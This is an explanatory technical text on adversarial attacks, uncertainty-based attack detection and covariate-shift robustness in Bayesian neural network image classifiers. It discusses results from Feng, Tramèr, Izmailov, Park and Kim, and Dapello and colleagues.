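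Later that year, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) attacked uncertainty directly in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. They used a Gaussian process classifier in place of a BNN, because a BNN's uncertainty changes too erratically with the input to study easily. They found that the classifier's confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when its output is wrong. This matters for Gal and Smith's theorem, which requires uncertainty like that of a Gaussian process. Gal and Smith also warn that some Gaussian processes become uncertain too slowly, depending on the kernel.

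### Re-testing the cats-and-dogs result

Feng and colleagues found two faults in Smith and Gal's code that affected the detector, besides the double softmax that weakened the attack. The first was in the use of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's activations. This layer uses the statistics of the current group of images during training, but should use fixed values at test time. Smith and Gal's code left it in training mode and processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate groups. The network's output could therefore depend on which group an image was in, information that a real detector would not have.

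The second fault was that the code cut off the noisy images' pixel values at 1, although they ran from 0 to 255. This removed nearly all the content and made the images very similar to each other. The network's epistemic uncertainty about them was low, and because they counted as unattacked, mutual information appeared to separate attacked from unattacked images better than it did.

With the faults corrected, detection was no better than random even against the original kind of attack, and mutual information had no advantage over total entropy. Feng and colleagues then tried a stronger attack, which first fooled the network with dropout switched off and then used 40 steps to lower the uncertainty of the dropout version. This attack reduced accuracy to 2 per cent and made the detector reject clean images before attacked ones. Feng and colleagues didn't recalculate the AUC, so there is no corrected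 figure to compare with 0.71.

### Average selective accuracy

Feng and colleagues use average selective accuracy, which combines detection with classification, instead of the AUC. They rank the test inputs by total uncertainty, reject the most uncertain ones, and measure accuracy on the rest. They repeat this for every rejection rate from 0 to 99 per cent and take the area under the resulting curve as the score.

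Suppose half of the inputs are attacked, and the network classifies every clean input correctly and every attacked one incorrectly. Accuracy is 50 per cent before any inputs are rejected. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked inputs first, so accuracy reaches 100 per cent once half of the inputs have been rejected, and stays there. If accuracy rises in a straight line, it averages 75 per cent over the first half of the curve and 100 per cent over the second, or 87.5 per cent overall. The worst detector rejects all the clean inputs first. If accuracy then falls in a straight line from 50 per cent to zero, it averages 25 per cent over the first half and zero over the second, or 12.5 per cent overall. A random detector rejects both kinds at the same rate, so accuracy stays at 50 per cent.

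Feng and colleagues give these limits, but the straight line is an approximation. If a perfect detector rejects 25 of 100 inputs, 50 of the remaining 75 are clean, so accuracy is 66.7 per cent and not 75. In general it is $0.5/(1-r)$ at rejection rate $r$, up to $r=0.5$. The area under the exact curve is

$$\int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + 0.5 = 0.5\ln 2 + 0.5 \approx 84.7\%.$$

The same calculation gives 15.3 per cent for the worst detector, so a score of 17 or 18 per cent is very close to the worst possible.

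Feng and colleagues tested the networks from the previous section with FGSM, 40-step PGD and a two-stage attack called PGD+. FGSM and PGD target only accuracy. PGD+ takes 40 steps to change the predicted label and then another 40 to lower the uncertainty, while staying within the original perturbation limit.

| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
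| MNIST, MC dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, variational (weights) | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, variational (functions) | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST, MC dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| FashionMNIST, variational (weights) | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| FashionMNIST, variational (functions) | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
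| CIFAR-10, variational (weights) | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, variational (functions) | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The FGSM scores can exceed the 84.7 per cent limit because FGSM leaves some attacked images correctly classified. These scores may explain why earlier studies with weak attacks had such encouraging results.

Feng and colleagues summarise the table by saying that all methods fail and come quite close to the minimum. That is fair for the approximate methods but not for HMC on MNIST, which stays about 10 points above random under PGD+, so its uncertainty still contained some information about which images had been attacked. That score is less than a third of the way from random to perfect, and on FashionMNIST the HMC network did worse than random.

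The reason for the MNIST result isn't clear. HMC scored highest on both datasets under PGD and PGD+, which fits Gal and Smith's view that better approximations of the posterior give better uncertainty. But the HMC run was short and used only 10,000 training images, so it may not represent the true posterior well. A stronger attack on its uncertainty might also remove its remaining advantage.

### Low uncertainty without trying

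For the approximate methods, PGD alone brought the scores well below random, even though reducing uncertainty was not part of its objective. A two-class example shows how this can happen. Suppose the averaged probability of the correct label starts at 0.99, which gives an entropy of 0.08 bits. One step might lower the probability to 0.4, which changes the label but raises the entropy to 0.97 bits, so a detector would flag the image. If the attack continues until the probability is 0.001, the entropy falls to 0.01 bits, and the prediction is less uncertain than it was for the original image.

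The argument for detection depends on plausible networks disagreeing about attacked images. If they did, extra attack steps could not make the averaged prediction this certain. The networks sampled by the approximate methods must largely agree on the same wrong label, so they are vulnerable even where their uncertainty is low.

Feng and colleagues also tested images clearly unlike the training data, for which low uncertainty is harder to justify than for attacked images that stay close to it. They mixed MNIST digits with clothing pictures from FashionMNIST, which a digit classifier should reject, and used PGD to lower the uncertainty on the clothing pictures only. Before the attack, all four methods scored about 84 per cent, close to the maximum. Afterwards, HMC scored 47.2 per cent and the other three between 15.5 and 20.0 per cent. With a small change, a picture of clothing could get a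 more certain prediction than a real digit. This contradicts the second of Gal and Smith's conditions, at least for the approximate methods.

### From a detector to a classifier

There is also a theoretical reason to be sceptical of any detector that seems to work very well. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a detector robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon$ can be used to build a classifier robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon/2$. He calls a detector robust on an image if it classifies the clean image correctly and, for every perturbation within $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects the input.

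Given an image that an attacker has changed by at most $\epsilon/2$, the classifier runs the detector. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the attacked image for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image is within $\epsilon/2$ of the input and the detector accepts it. The search might find a different image first, but that image is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the clean one. The detector is robust at that distance, so it must give the correct label to any image it accepts there. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

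The construction is not a practical defence because an accepted image is hard to find. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which gives about $10^{2931}$ candidates. Gradient methods could search faster, but with a neural network they are not guaranteed to find an accepted image.

Tramèr uses this result as a plausibility check. If a detector has 90 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, a classifier with 90 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255 must also exist. The best CIFAR-10 classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79 per cent. The implied classifier needs enormous computation but no additional training data. Tramèr argues that researchers know of no way to gain that much robustness from extra computation alone, and that current classifiers seem to be limited by data. This argument is a judgement about the state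 of the field and not part of the proof.

He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best known. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 2.9, when the best classifier had 30 per cent at half that budget. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector. The gap was smaller for Feinman and colleagues' detector, which implied a classifier with 43 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the best known. Carlini and Wagner's attack is stronger evidence against that detector than the reduction is.

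Detection may still be useful despite the reduction. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives an inefficient detector robust at $\epsilon$, so letting a model reject inputs could double the perturbation size it withstands. Certified defences, which have mathematical guarantees, roughly match this factor of two. One certified classifier has 39 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector has 37 per cent at 8/255.

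A BNN with poor accuracy under attack could still be good at detecting attacked inputs. The classifier in the proof is the BNN combined with the search, and this combination could be robust even if the BNN alone is not. The evidence against uncertainty as a detector therefore has to come from attacks such as PGD+.

### Modelling the attacker

A BNN's posterior describes uncertainty about the weights and treats the image as given. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) add uncertainty about what the attacker did to the image. They accept that Bayesian predictions are vulnerable, citing PGD+ and two further attacks from 2025. One version of their defence treats the original image as unknown and averages the predictions for the clean images an attacker could have turned into the observed one, weighting each by its probability.

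This resembles the search in Tramèr's construction, and it also takes a lot of computation. The simplest version compares the input with the entire training set and requires the probability that an attack would turn one image into another. That probability has no closed formula for multi-step attacks such as PGD. Arce and colleagues therefore use a second version, which trains the network on a distribution of possible attacks and includes ordinary adversarial training as a special case. The training then has to provide the robustness that the posterior over weights did not provide by itself.

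## Why Bayesian averaging can fail where the training data hardly vary

Bayesian neural networks can also fail on images that nobody altered to fool them. In the HMC study that used 512 processors, Izmailov and colleagues tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with many kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. On clean images, averaging 720 HMC samples was more accurate than any other method they tried, including an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. On the damaged images, it was the least accurate method, and for most kinds of damage it was less accurate than a single ordinary network.

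Pixelation replaces small blocks of an image with uniform squares. At the highest severity, the HMC network classified 44 per cent of the images correctly and a MAP network 69 per cent, although the HMC network was more than 5 percentage points better on clean images. People can still recognise the pixelated objects. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tried to explain such failures in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that the test images differ from the training images, while the correct label for any given image stays the same.

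Izmailov and colleagues found that the HMC network's uncertainty estimates, as well as its accuracy, could be worse than MAP's on damaged images. With a smaller convolutional network, under severe pixelation and one kind of noise, HMC gave the correct labels lower log-probabilities than MAP did, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. This weakens the defense that HMC is just being suitably uncertain about damaged images.

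### The always-black pixel

Many pixels near the border of an MNIST image are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. In a fully connected network, each pixel has its own weight for each unit in the first layer. The weight $v$ of an always-black pixel is always multiplied by zero during training, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats $v$ as independent of the other weights $W'$, the posterior splits into two factors:

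$$p(v, W' \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D}\mid W')\,p(W')\big]\,p(v).$$

The posterior distribution of $v$ is therefore the same as its prior, however many images the training set contains. Every network sampled from the posterior has a random value of $v$. The MAP solution uses the most probable value, which is zero for the usual Gaussian prior.

The difference matters only when that pixel isn't black in a test image. If noise turns the pixel grey, the MAP network ignores it, but each sampled network multiplies the new value by a random number and passes the result to the next layer.

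The same thing can happen when no pixel is constant. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, so that a unit receives $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = (w_1+w_2)x_1$. The training data can determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. The weight pairs (1, 1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3) all give the same result on those images. If a test image has $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, they give 1, 3 and −1. Of these pairs, (1, 1) has the highest density under a Gaussian prior, because its squared weights have the smallest sum.

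Izmailov and colleagues' general proposition covers any linear relation that all training images satisfy, $\sum_j c_jx_j = c_0$. For a unit with weights $w_j$ and bias $b$, the combination

$$w_c = \sum_j c_jw_j - c_0b$$

keeps its prior distribution (with the coefficients scaled so that their squares add up to 1), and MAP sets it to zero. The proof treats the bias as the weight on an input that always equals 1. It then uses the fact that independent Gaussian weights of equal variance have the same distribution in any rotated coordinate system. One can therefore rotate the inputs so that the constant combination becomes a coordinate of its own, which behaves exactly like an always-black pixel.

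A convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image, so the training data can determine all of them even if a border pixel is always black. The proposition still applies if all the patches the kernel covers satisfy the same linear relation.

The proposition also states that the averaged prediction will depend on changes in the constant direction. The formal argument for this part is less complete. It covers only sufficiently large changes, and it assumes that the other weights are bounded, which is not true of weights with a Gaussian prior.

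The failure also requires a nonlinear model. In Bayesian linear regression, the posterior mean of the weights equals the MAP solution, so Bayesian averaging and MAP give the same prediction. The weights that the data leave undetermined make the prediction more uncertain but don't change its mean.

### Noise along principal components

Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in the data and orders them by variance. They projected the first-layer weights of MNIST networks onto these directions. Along the low-variance directions, the HMC weights matched the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. They found the same pattern in a convolutional network when they analysed image patches instead of whole images.

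They then added Gaussian noise to the test images, along either the 50 components with the highest variance or the 50 with the lowest. The HMC and MAP networks were similarly robust to noise along the high-variance components. The MAP network was very robust to noise along the low-variance components, but the HMC network was not. This is much better evidence than the results on damaged images alone, because the proposition predicts that the networks should differ only along the low-variance components.

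Variational inference provides another test, because its usual independent Gaussians can't represent individually uncertain weights whose combination is fixed. In the example with two equal pixels, the data fix the sum of the weights. Independent Gaussians can keep this sum nearly fixed only if both weights have a narrow spread, which also makes their difference nearly fixed. The approximation therefore removes much of the freedom that causes the problem, though it can still match the prior for the weight of an always-black pixel.

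The table gives accuracies for fully connected networks on MNIST.

| Test images | MAP | Variational | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Increased brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The explanation fits the noise row well but doesn't account for the variational network beating MAP on brightness and stripes. Other approximations avoid the failure for related reasons. An ensemble of separately trained networks averages several approximate MAP solutions, and MC dropout starts from one. Good performance on corrupted images can therefore indicate that a method approximates the posterior badly.

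Taking more samples does not solve the problem. Increasing the number of HMC samples from 100 to 1,200 raised accuracy on the brightened digits only from 22.3 to 23.4 per cent. More training data can help if they vary in directions where the earlier data were constant. With 50 training digits, accuracy on ordinary test images was 53.4 per cent for HMC and 66.4 per cent for MAP. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90 per cent.

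In the earlier study, Izmailov and colleagues explained the poor robustness differently. Each HMC sample fits the training data less closely than an ordinary network does. Averaging the samples more than makes up for this on clean images, but not on noisy ones. On MNIST with strong noise, an ordinary network reached nearly 60 per cent accuracy, while a single HMC sample reached about 20 per cent.

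They supported this by sampling from a "cold" posterior, which raises the product of likelihood and prior to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1. This concentrates the samples on better-fitting weights, and at $T=0.001$ the HMC network was about as robust as the ordinary one. But the explanation based on the always-black pixel predicts the same improvement. Raising a Gaussian prior to the power $1/T$ multiplies its variance by $T$, so $T=0.001$ makes the weights that the data don't determine about 32 times smaller.

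The later paper tested a cold posterior ($T=0.01$) on many kinds of image corruption. It helped against some noise but made results worse on brightened and striped digits, and the overall improvement was small. Random weights in directions where the training data are constant evidently explain only part of the problem.

### A prior matched to the training images

If the trouble comes from weights that keep their prior, one remedy is a prior that makes those weights small. Izmailov and colleagues proposed such a prior, EmpCov, for the first layer:

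$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training images (or of their patches, for a convolutional layer), $\alpha$ scales $\Sigma$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number (not the perturbation budget). Along a principal component with variance $\sigma_i^2$, the prior variance of the weights is $\alpha\sigma_i^2+\epsilon$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, the weights have a standard deviation of about 1 along a component with variance 1, but only 0.01 along a direction in which the training data do not vary. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

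EmpCov made HMC networks more robust in both main experiments, which used a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest for noise and for test images from a different dataset, and the results were competitive with an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. This improvement supports the explanation more strongly than a comparison between HMC and MAP does, because the HMC networks with and without EmpCov both average over a posterior and differ only in the prior. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the HMC network with EmpCov still did worse than MAP.

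EmpCov raised the accuracy of a convolutional network on MNIST under Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent, but it hardly helped with brightness or fog. Izmailov and colleagues traced these failures to the sum of each kernel's weights, which determines how far a uniform brightening shifts the kernel's output. A large negative shift can leave a unit with zero output everywhere.

They therefore tried a second prior, which favours kernels whose weights sum to nearly zero. This prior greatly improved the results for brightness and fog but not for Gaussian noise. The negative logarithm of its extra term is proportional to the absolute value of the sum of the weights, which Kanai and colleagues' Absum also penalises.

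A covariance matrix also does not indicate which variation is relevant to the label. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with a version of MNIST in which ten added pixels revealed the class during training but not at test time. EmpCov reduced a fully connected HMC network's accuracy from 90.8 to 87.0 per cent. The misleading pixels varied a lot in the training images, so the prior allowed large weights on them.

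### From low variance to high frequency

The example of two equal pixels suggests that photographs hardly vary in high-frequency patterns. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so their difference, which is a high-frequency pattern, varies much less than their average.

For whole natural images, Godfrey and colleagues cite earlier work showing that power at frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/|f|^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ about 1. At that rate, a wave with 16 cycles across the image would have a sixteenth of the power of a wave with one cycle. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues instead describe amplitude as falling in inverse proportion to frequency, which would reduce the power by a factor of 256. Godfrey and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette also show that the variance is heavily concentrated at low frequencies.

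They also found little correlation between different frequencies, so the wave patterns are approximately the principal components of the images. The low-variance directions in photographs are therefore largely high-frequency ones. A prior like EmpCov would favour first-layer weights that respond weakly to fine detail. Izmailov and colleagues didn't measure the networks' frequency sensitivity, so this interpretation is untested.

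MNIST is different because its borders are blank. It has so many always-black pixels that the 50 lowest-variance components probably lie mainly in the border. Changing a single border pixel adds equal energy at every spatial frequency, and brightening a wide strip of the border adds mostly low frequencies. The principal-component test therefore tests variance rather than spatial frequency. The brightness results show the same distinction, since adding a constant to every pixel changes only the zero frequency but damaged the HMC network more than Gaussian noise did.

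The CIFAR-10 results are closer to a test of frequency, since random noise adds much more fine detail than photographs normally contain. HMC networks were especially vulnerable to noise, where EmpCov helped most, but also to blur. If the low-variance directions are high-frequency waves, blurring only shrinks components that are already small, so it should not activate the undetermined weights. Pixelation is harder to group with either noise or blur, because it removes detail inside each block but adds sharp edges between blocks. Izmailov and colleagues tested EmpCov on smaller networks than the ResNet that scored 44 per cent, so they haven't shown that undetermined weights caused that failure.

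### Zero slope on the data, a large effect away from them

The failure in constant directions is closely related to the gradient-cancellation theorem, although the two seem to contradict each other. The theorem states that the average output of an idealised BNN has zero slope at right angles to the data. If a weight keeps a prior centred on zero, positive and negative values are equally probable, and their first-order effects on the output cancel.

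A single unit shows why the cancellation does not last. This is an invented illustration and not a model of a trained network. Let the unit use a ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero:

$$f(t) = \max(0,\ 1+tw).$$

Here $t$ is how far the input has moved in a direction that was constant during training, and $w$ is the weight in that direction. The data say nothing about $w$, so it keeps its prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For positive $t$, the average output is

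$$\mathbb{E}_w[f(t)] = \Phi(1/t) + t\,\varphi(1/t),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. The slope of this average is $\varphi(1/t)$, which goes to zero as $t$ does.

| $t$ | Output with $w=1$ | Output with $w=-1$ | Average over all $w$ | MAP output ($w=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.004 | 1 |
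| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.40 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 2.15 | 1 |

At $t=0.5$, one network's output rises by 0.5 and the other's falls by 0.5. At $t=2$, one output rises by 2 but the other can fall only by 1, because the ReLU stops it at zero. The average output over all weights therefore rises from 1 to about 1.40. The average can change a lot away from the data even if its slope on the data is zero. Bortolussi and colleagues also point out that their theorem concerns only the average, and that the slopes of the individual networks still vary. In this example, each network's slope at $t=0$ is its own $w$.

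The distance matters when comparing corruption with an attack. Suppose 50 directions are constant and the weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the value used in most of Izmailov and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian priors. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 in each direction shifts a unit's input by about $0.1 \times 3 \times \sqrt{50} = 2.1$, which corresponds to $t=2.1$ if the unit's usual input is 1. A change of 0.1 in each direction shifts it by only about 0.07, and the average output hardly moves. Izmailov and colleagues note that adversarial attacks generally involve much smaller changes than covariate shift, but they didn't test any attacks.

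Their proposition also implies that, with an exact posterior and the same Gaussian prior in every direction, the averaged prediction depends on how far an image moves within the constant directions, but not on which way it moves. Random noise within these directions therefore does as much damage as a carefully chosen perturbation of the same Euclidean length.

A practical BNN averages only a limited number of networks, so some directions remain worse than others. Even so, undetermined weights alone probably can't explain why the attacks that Feng and colleagues used broke BNNs almost completely.

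### Why ordinary networks still respond to fine detail

MAP sets weights to zero in directions where the training data are constant, such as a pixel that is always black. High-frequency content in photographs has a small variance, so ordinary networks can still respond to it, and those trained on CIFAR-10 make many errors when someone adds high-frequency waves to an image.

In a linear model with squared error, according to the formula from Godfrey and colleagues, the MAP weight at a frequency with variance $\tau$ is $\tau/(\lambda+\tau)$ times the weight that training would find without a penalty. This factor is zero only when $\tau$ is zero. In the corresponding Bayesian model, the weight's posterior variance is $\lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$ times its prior variance. The two factors add up to 1, so less of the prior variance remains when training has more influence on the weight.

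The penalty is $\lambda = \sigma^2/(n\alpha^2)$ for $n$ training images, label noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\alpha^2$. With 50,000 images, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\alpha^2=0.01$, the penalty is 0.002. The numbers below are for illustration only.

| Variance of the images in a direction | Share of the unpenalised weight that MAP keeps | Share of the prior variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MAP weight is zero | 100% |
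| 0.0002 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.002 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 91% | 9% |

With enough training images, a model can learn a weight even for a direction with little variance. Yin and colleagues showed that high frequencies also carry information about the label, so a model can reduce its training loss by using them.

Ordinary training only approximates the MAP solution. In linear regression, gradient descent learns a weight at a rate proportional to the variance of its input, so a direction with a sixteenth of the variance takes 16 times as long to learn. If the training images don't vary along a direction, they provide no gradient there, so without a penalty on large weights, the weight keeps its initial value.

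Izmailov and colleagues found that unpenalised MNIST networks were still competitive with penalised ones on damaged images, probably because their weights started close to zero. When they increased the initial weights, robustness to most kinds of damage fell. An ordinary network's tolerance of noise in directions where the training data are constant therefore depends partly on its initial weights.

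In the linear model, the average weight under the posterior equals the MAP weight, so the averaged prediction is just as sensitive to fine detail as the MAP prediction. Averaging cancels only the individual networks' differences from that average. In a nonlinear network the two predictions may differ, but averaging still leaves any sensitivity that all the sampled networks share.

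## Do averaging and internal noise work by filtering high frequencies?

If plausible networks disagreed mainly about fine detail, averaging them would act as a low-pass filter. Park and Kim (2021) come close to claiming this in *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*. They add blur layers to networks with MC dropout and argue that a blur does the same job as an ensemble. Other researchers add noise inside a network, partly because neurons in the brain are noisy. Noise does make a network harder to attack, but it can also make an attack look weaker than it is.

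### A blur layer as a cheap ensemble

MC dropout can need up to fifty passes through the network to predict well. Park and Kim try to get some of the benefit in a single pass. In a convolutional network, each filter produces a feature map, a grid of its responses across the image. Neighbouring points on the grid usually have similar values, so Park and Kim treat them as predictions from slightly different inputs and average them in groups of four. Before averaging, a bounded function limits each value so that it can stand in for a probability. They add a layer that does both steps just before each point where the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps.

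For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, two dropout passes with blur layers did as well on negative log-likelihood as fifty passes without them. Negative log-likelihood is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so lower values are better.

Equal scores don't imply the same mechanism, though. With fifty passes in both cases, adding the blur still lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.848 to 0.801 and raised accuracy from 77.3 to 78.9 per cent. It should have added little at that point if it only replaced extra passes. The blur also helped a network with no dropout. Park and Kim think part of the benefit arises during training, because averaging makes the loss change more smoothly with the weights.

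Some of the benefit doesn't require blurring. In a VGG-16 with dropout, scaling down the feature maps without blurring them reduced the negative log-likelihood from 1.133 to 0.995, while blurring them at the same places reduced it to 0.985. In a variant of VGG-16 with its layers in a different order, the blur on its own made predictions worse.

### Averaging networks and averaging positions

Park and Kim compared the feature maps of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without dropout, at the end of the network's first stage. Dropout hardly affected frequencies below 0.3π but added noise above that, where π is the frequency of a pattern that changes sign at every position. They also state a general proposition that ensembles filter high-frequency signals. In their short proof, they take a matrix of positive averaging weights that sum to one and cite a result that such a matrix is a low-pass filter.

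The proof applies to the blur layer, which mixes values from different positions within one map. An ensemble averages different networks' values at the same position, which does not inherently filter any spatial frequency more than another. The invented example below shows two networks' outputs at four neighbouring positions.

| Case | Network A | Network B | Average of A and B | Blurred A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
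| Both share a fast pattern | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| They disagree about a slow one | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 |

Averaging the networks keeps the fast pattern and removes the slow one. The blur does the reverse.

An ensemble would still filter high frequencies if its members differed mainly there, and Park and Kim's measurement seems to show that dropout passes do. But dropout switches off units at random, so its noise should have roughly the same energy at all frequencies. The noise probably stands out at high frequencies because feature maps contain little other signal there. Averaging many passes removes this noise, but that mostly undoes what dropout added and doesn't make the network less sensitive to fine detail in the image.

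A high frequency in a feature map also does not correspond to a high frequency in the image. At the end of the first stage, a standard ResNet-50 has one position for every four image pixels in each direction, so a pattern at 0.3π completes a cycle about every 27 image pixels. A blurred feature map can also carry information about the finest texture in the image. For example, applying the kernel (−1, 2, −1) to the alternating row 8, 2, 8, 2 gives outputs that alternate between 12 and −12. A ReLU turns these into 12, 0, 12, 0, and the blur gives a steady 6. A uniform row gives 0, so the network can still tell the two rows apart. Park and Kim's layer also applies a ReLU before the blur.

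### Attacks on blurred networks

We therefore need experiments to tell whether a blur layer makes a network less sensitive to fine image detail. Park and Kim added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs, one narrow frequency band at a time. High-frequency noise damaged the ResNet-50's performance the most, and the blur layers reduced that damage.

Their appendix qualifies this. The networks tolerated noise between 0.6π and 0.8π well but were especially vulnerable around 0.3π, where a cycle takes six or seven pixels. This resembles Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that ImageNet networks are most sensitive to middle frequencies. A small blur removes little of the noise around 0.3π. Averaging two neighbouring pixels multiplies a wave's amplitude by the cosine of half its frequency, so a wave at 0.3π keeps 89 per cent of its amplitude, one at 0.5π keeps 71 per cent, and only a wave at π is removed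 completely.

Park and Kim also attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with FGSM and PGD, with and without dropout, and with and without blur. The paper doesn't give the attack budget or the number of PGD steps.

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3% | 7.5% |
| With blur | 30.3% | 9.0% |
| With MC dropout | 30.3% | 12.2% |
| With both | 32.6% | 13.7% |

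The attack was probably mild, since PGD at the usual perturbation sizes reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero. Even so, the blur raised accuracy by only about two percentage points under FGSM and one and a half under PGD.

The design is useful because it varies filtering and averaging separately. Under PGD, the blur adds 1.5 points with or without dropout, and dropout adds 4.7 points with or without the blur layers. If both worked by removing the same high frequencies, each should add less when the other is present. These are small differences on a single architecture, but they suggest two separate effects.

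The gain from blurring seems to come from filtering high frequencies. When Park and Kim restricted FGSM to one frequency band at a time, the blurred network was particularly robust to perturbations above 0.3π. The gain from dropout is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't state how many dropout passes the attacker averaged when computing gradients.

### A noisy model of the visual cortex

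Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first layers of a convolutional network with a model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. The resulting networks, called VOneNets, resist attacks better than ordinary networks, even without adversarial training. The cortex model uses fixed Gabor filters, short wave patterns that each respond to a particular orientation and range of spatial frequencies. It also adds random noise to the filters' outputs, with a strength fitted to recordings from monkey neurons.

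Either the filters or the noise might explain the earlier model's robustness. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) recall that the model was significantly more robust when trained with noise, even if researchers switched the noise off for the attack. They also recall that noise gave less protection when added to ordinary convolutional filters. The filters therefore affect how well the noise works, but this comparison alone doesn't show whether their spatial frequencies are the reason.

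Dapello and colleagues then took many slightly perturbed copies of one image and followed networks' responses to them from layer to layer. The responses stayed close together in an adversarially trained network but spread out in a VOneNet, as they did in an ordinary network. The VOneNet's noise also spread out its responses to the unaltered image. For small perturbations, the two sets of responses overlapped, so later layers couldn't reliably distinguish an attacked image from a clean one.

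They found the same pattern in an ordinary ResNet-50 with a noisy layer, so it seems to come from the noise and not from the Gabor filters. This mechanism doesn't favour any spatial frequency. The noise can mask a coarse perturbation as well as a fine one, provided the perturbation changes the responses only slightly.

The overlap was measured by training a linear classifier to separate the two clouds. The classifier did better as the attack grew stronger, so the noise hides only small perturbations. A small change in each unit isn't enough to hide an attack, because a classifier can add up the changes across units. Suppose an attack shifts each of 2,500 units by a quarter of the standard deviation of its noise. No single unit reliably reveals the attack, but if the noise is independent, the shifts add up to 12.5 times the standard deviation of the summed noise. The classifier for the ImageNet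 network had about as many samples as input dimensions, so it may have missed such combinations and overstated the overlap.

More noise hides larger perturbations but also makes classes harder to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, and accuracy under attack did not consistently rise.

### Testing with the noise switched off

Dapello and colleagues repeated the experiment with speech. They trained networks to identify which of 793 words occurred in the middle of a two-second clip, and added Gaussian noise to a model of the ear's output. An intermediate amount of noise made the networks most robust, though slightly less so than an adversarially trained network. As in vision, much of the gain remained when they attacked the networks with the noise off.

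With the noise off, the network is an ordinary fixed function, so averaging cannot explain its robustness and random gradients cannot mislead the attacker. Training with noise must have changed the weights. A linear model shows how this can amount to filtering. Let the score be $w\cdot x$, and add noise $n$ with covariance $C$ to the input during training. With squared error, the average loss is

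$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[(w\cdot(x+n)-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + w^\top C w.$$

If the noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the extra term is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights. This is the ordinary penalty on large weights. For photographs, it shrinks the high-frequency weights most.

In the toy classifier described earlier, training with noise of variance 1 would act like the penalty of $\lambda=1$ and cut the high-frequency weight from 2 to 0.4. For the cat image in that example, the shortest perturbation that flips the label would grow from 1.0 to 2.9, even with no noise added at test time.

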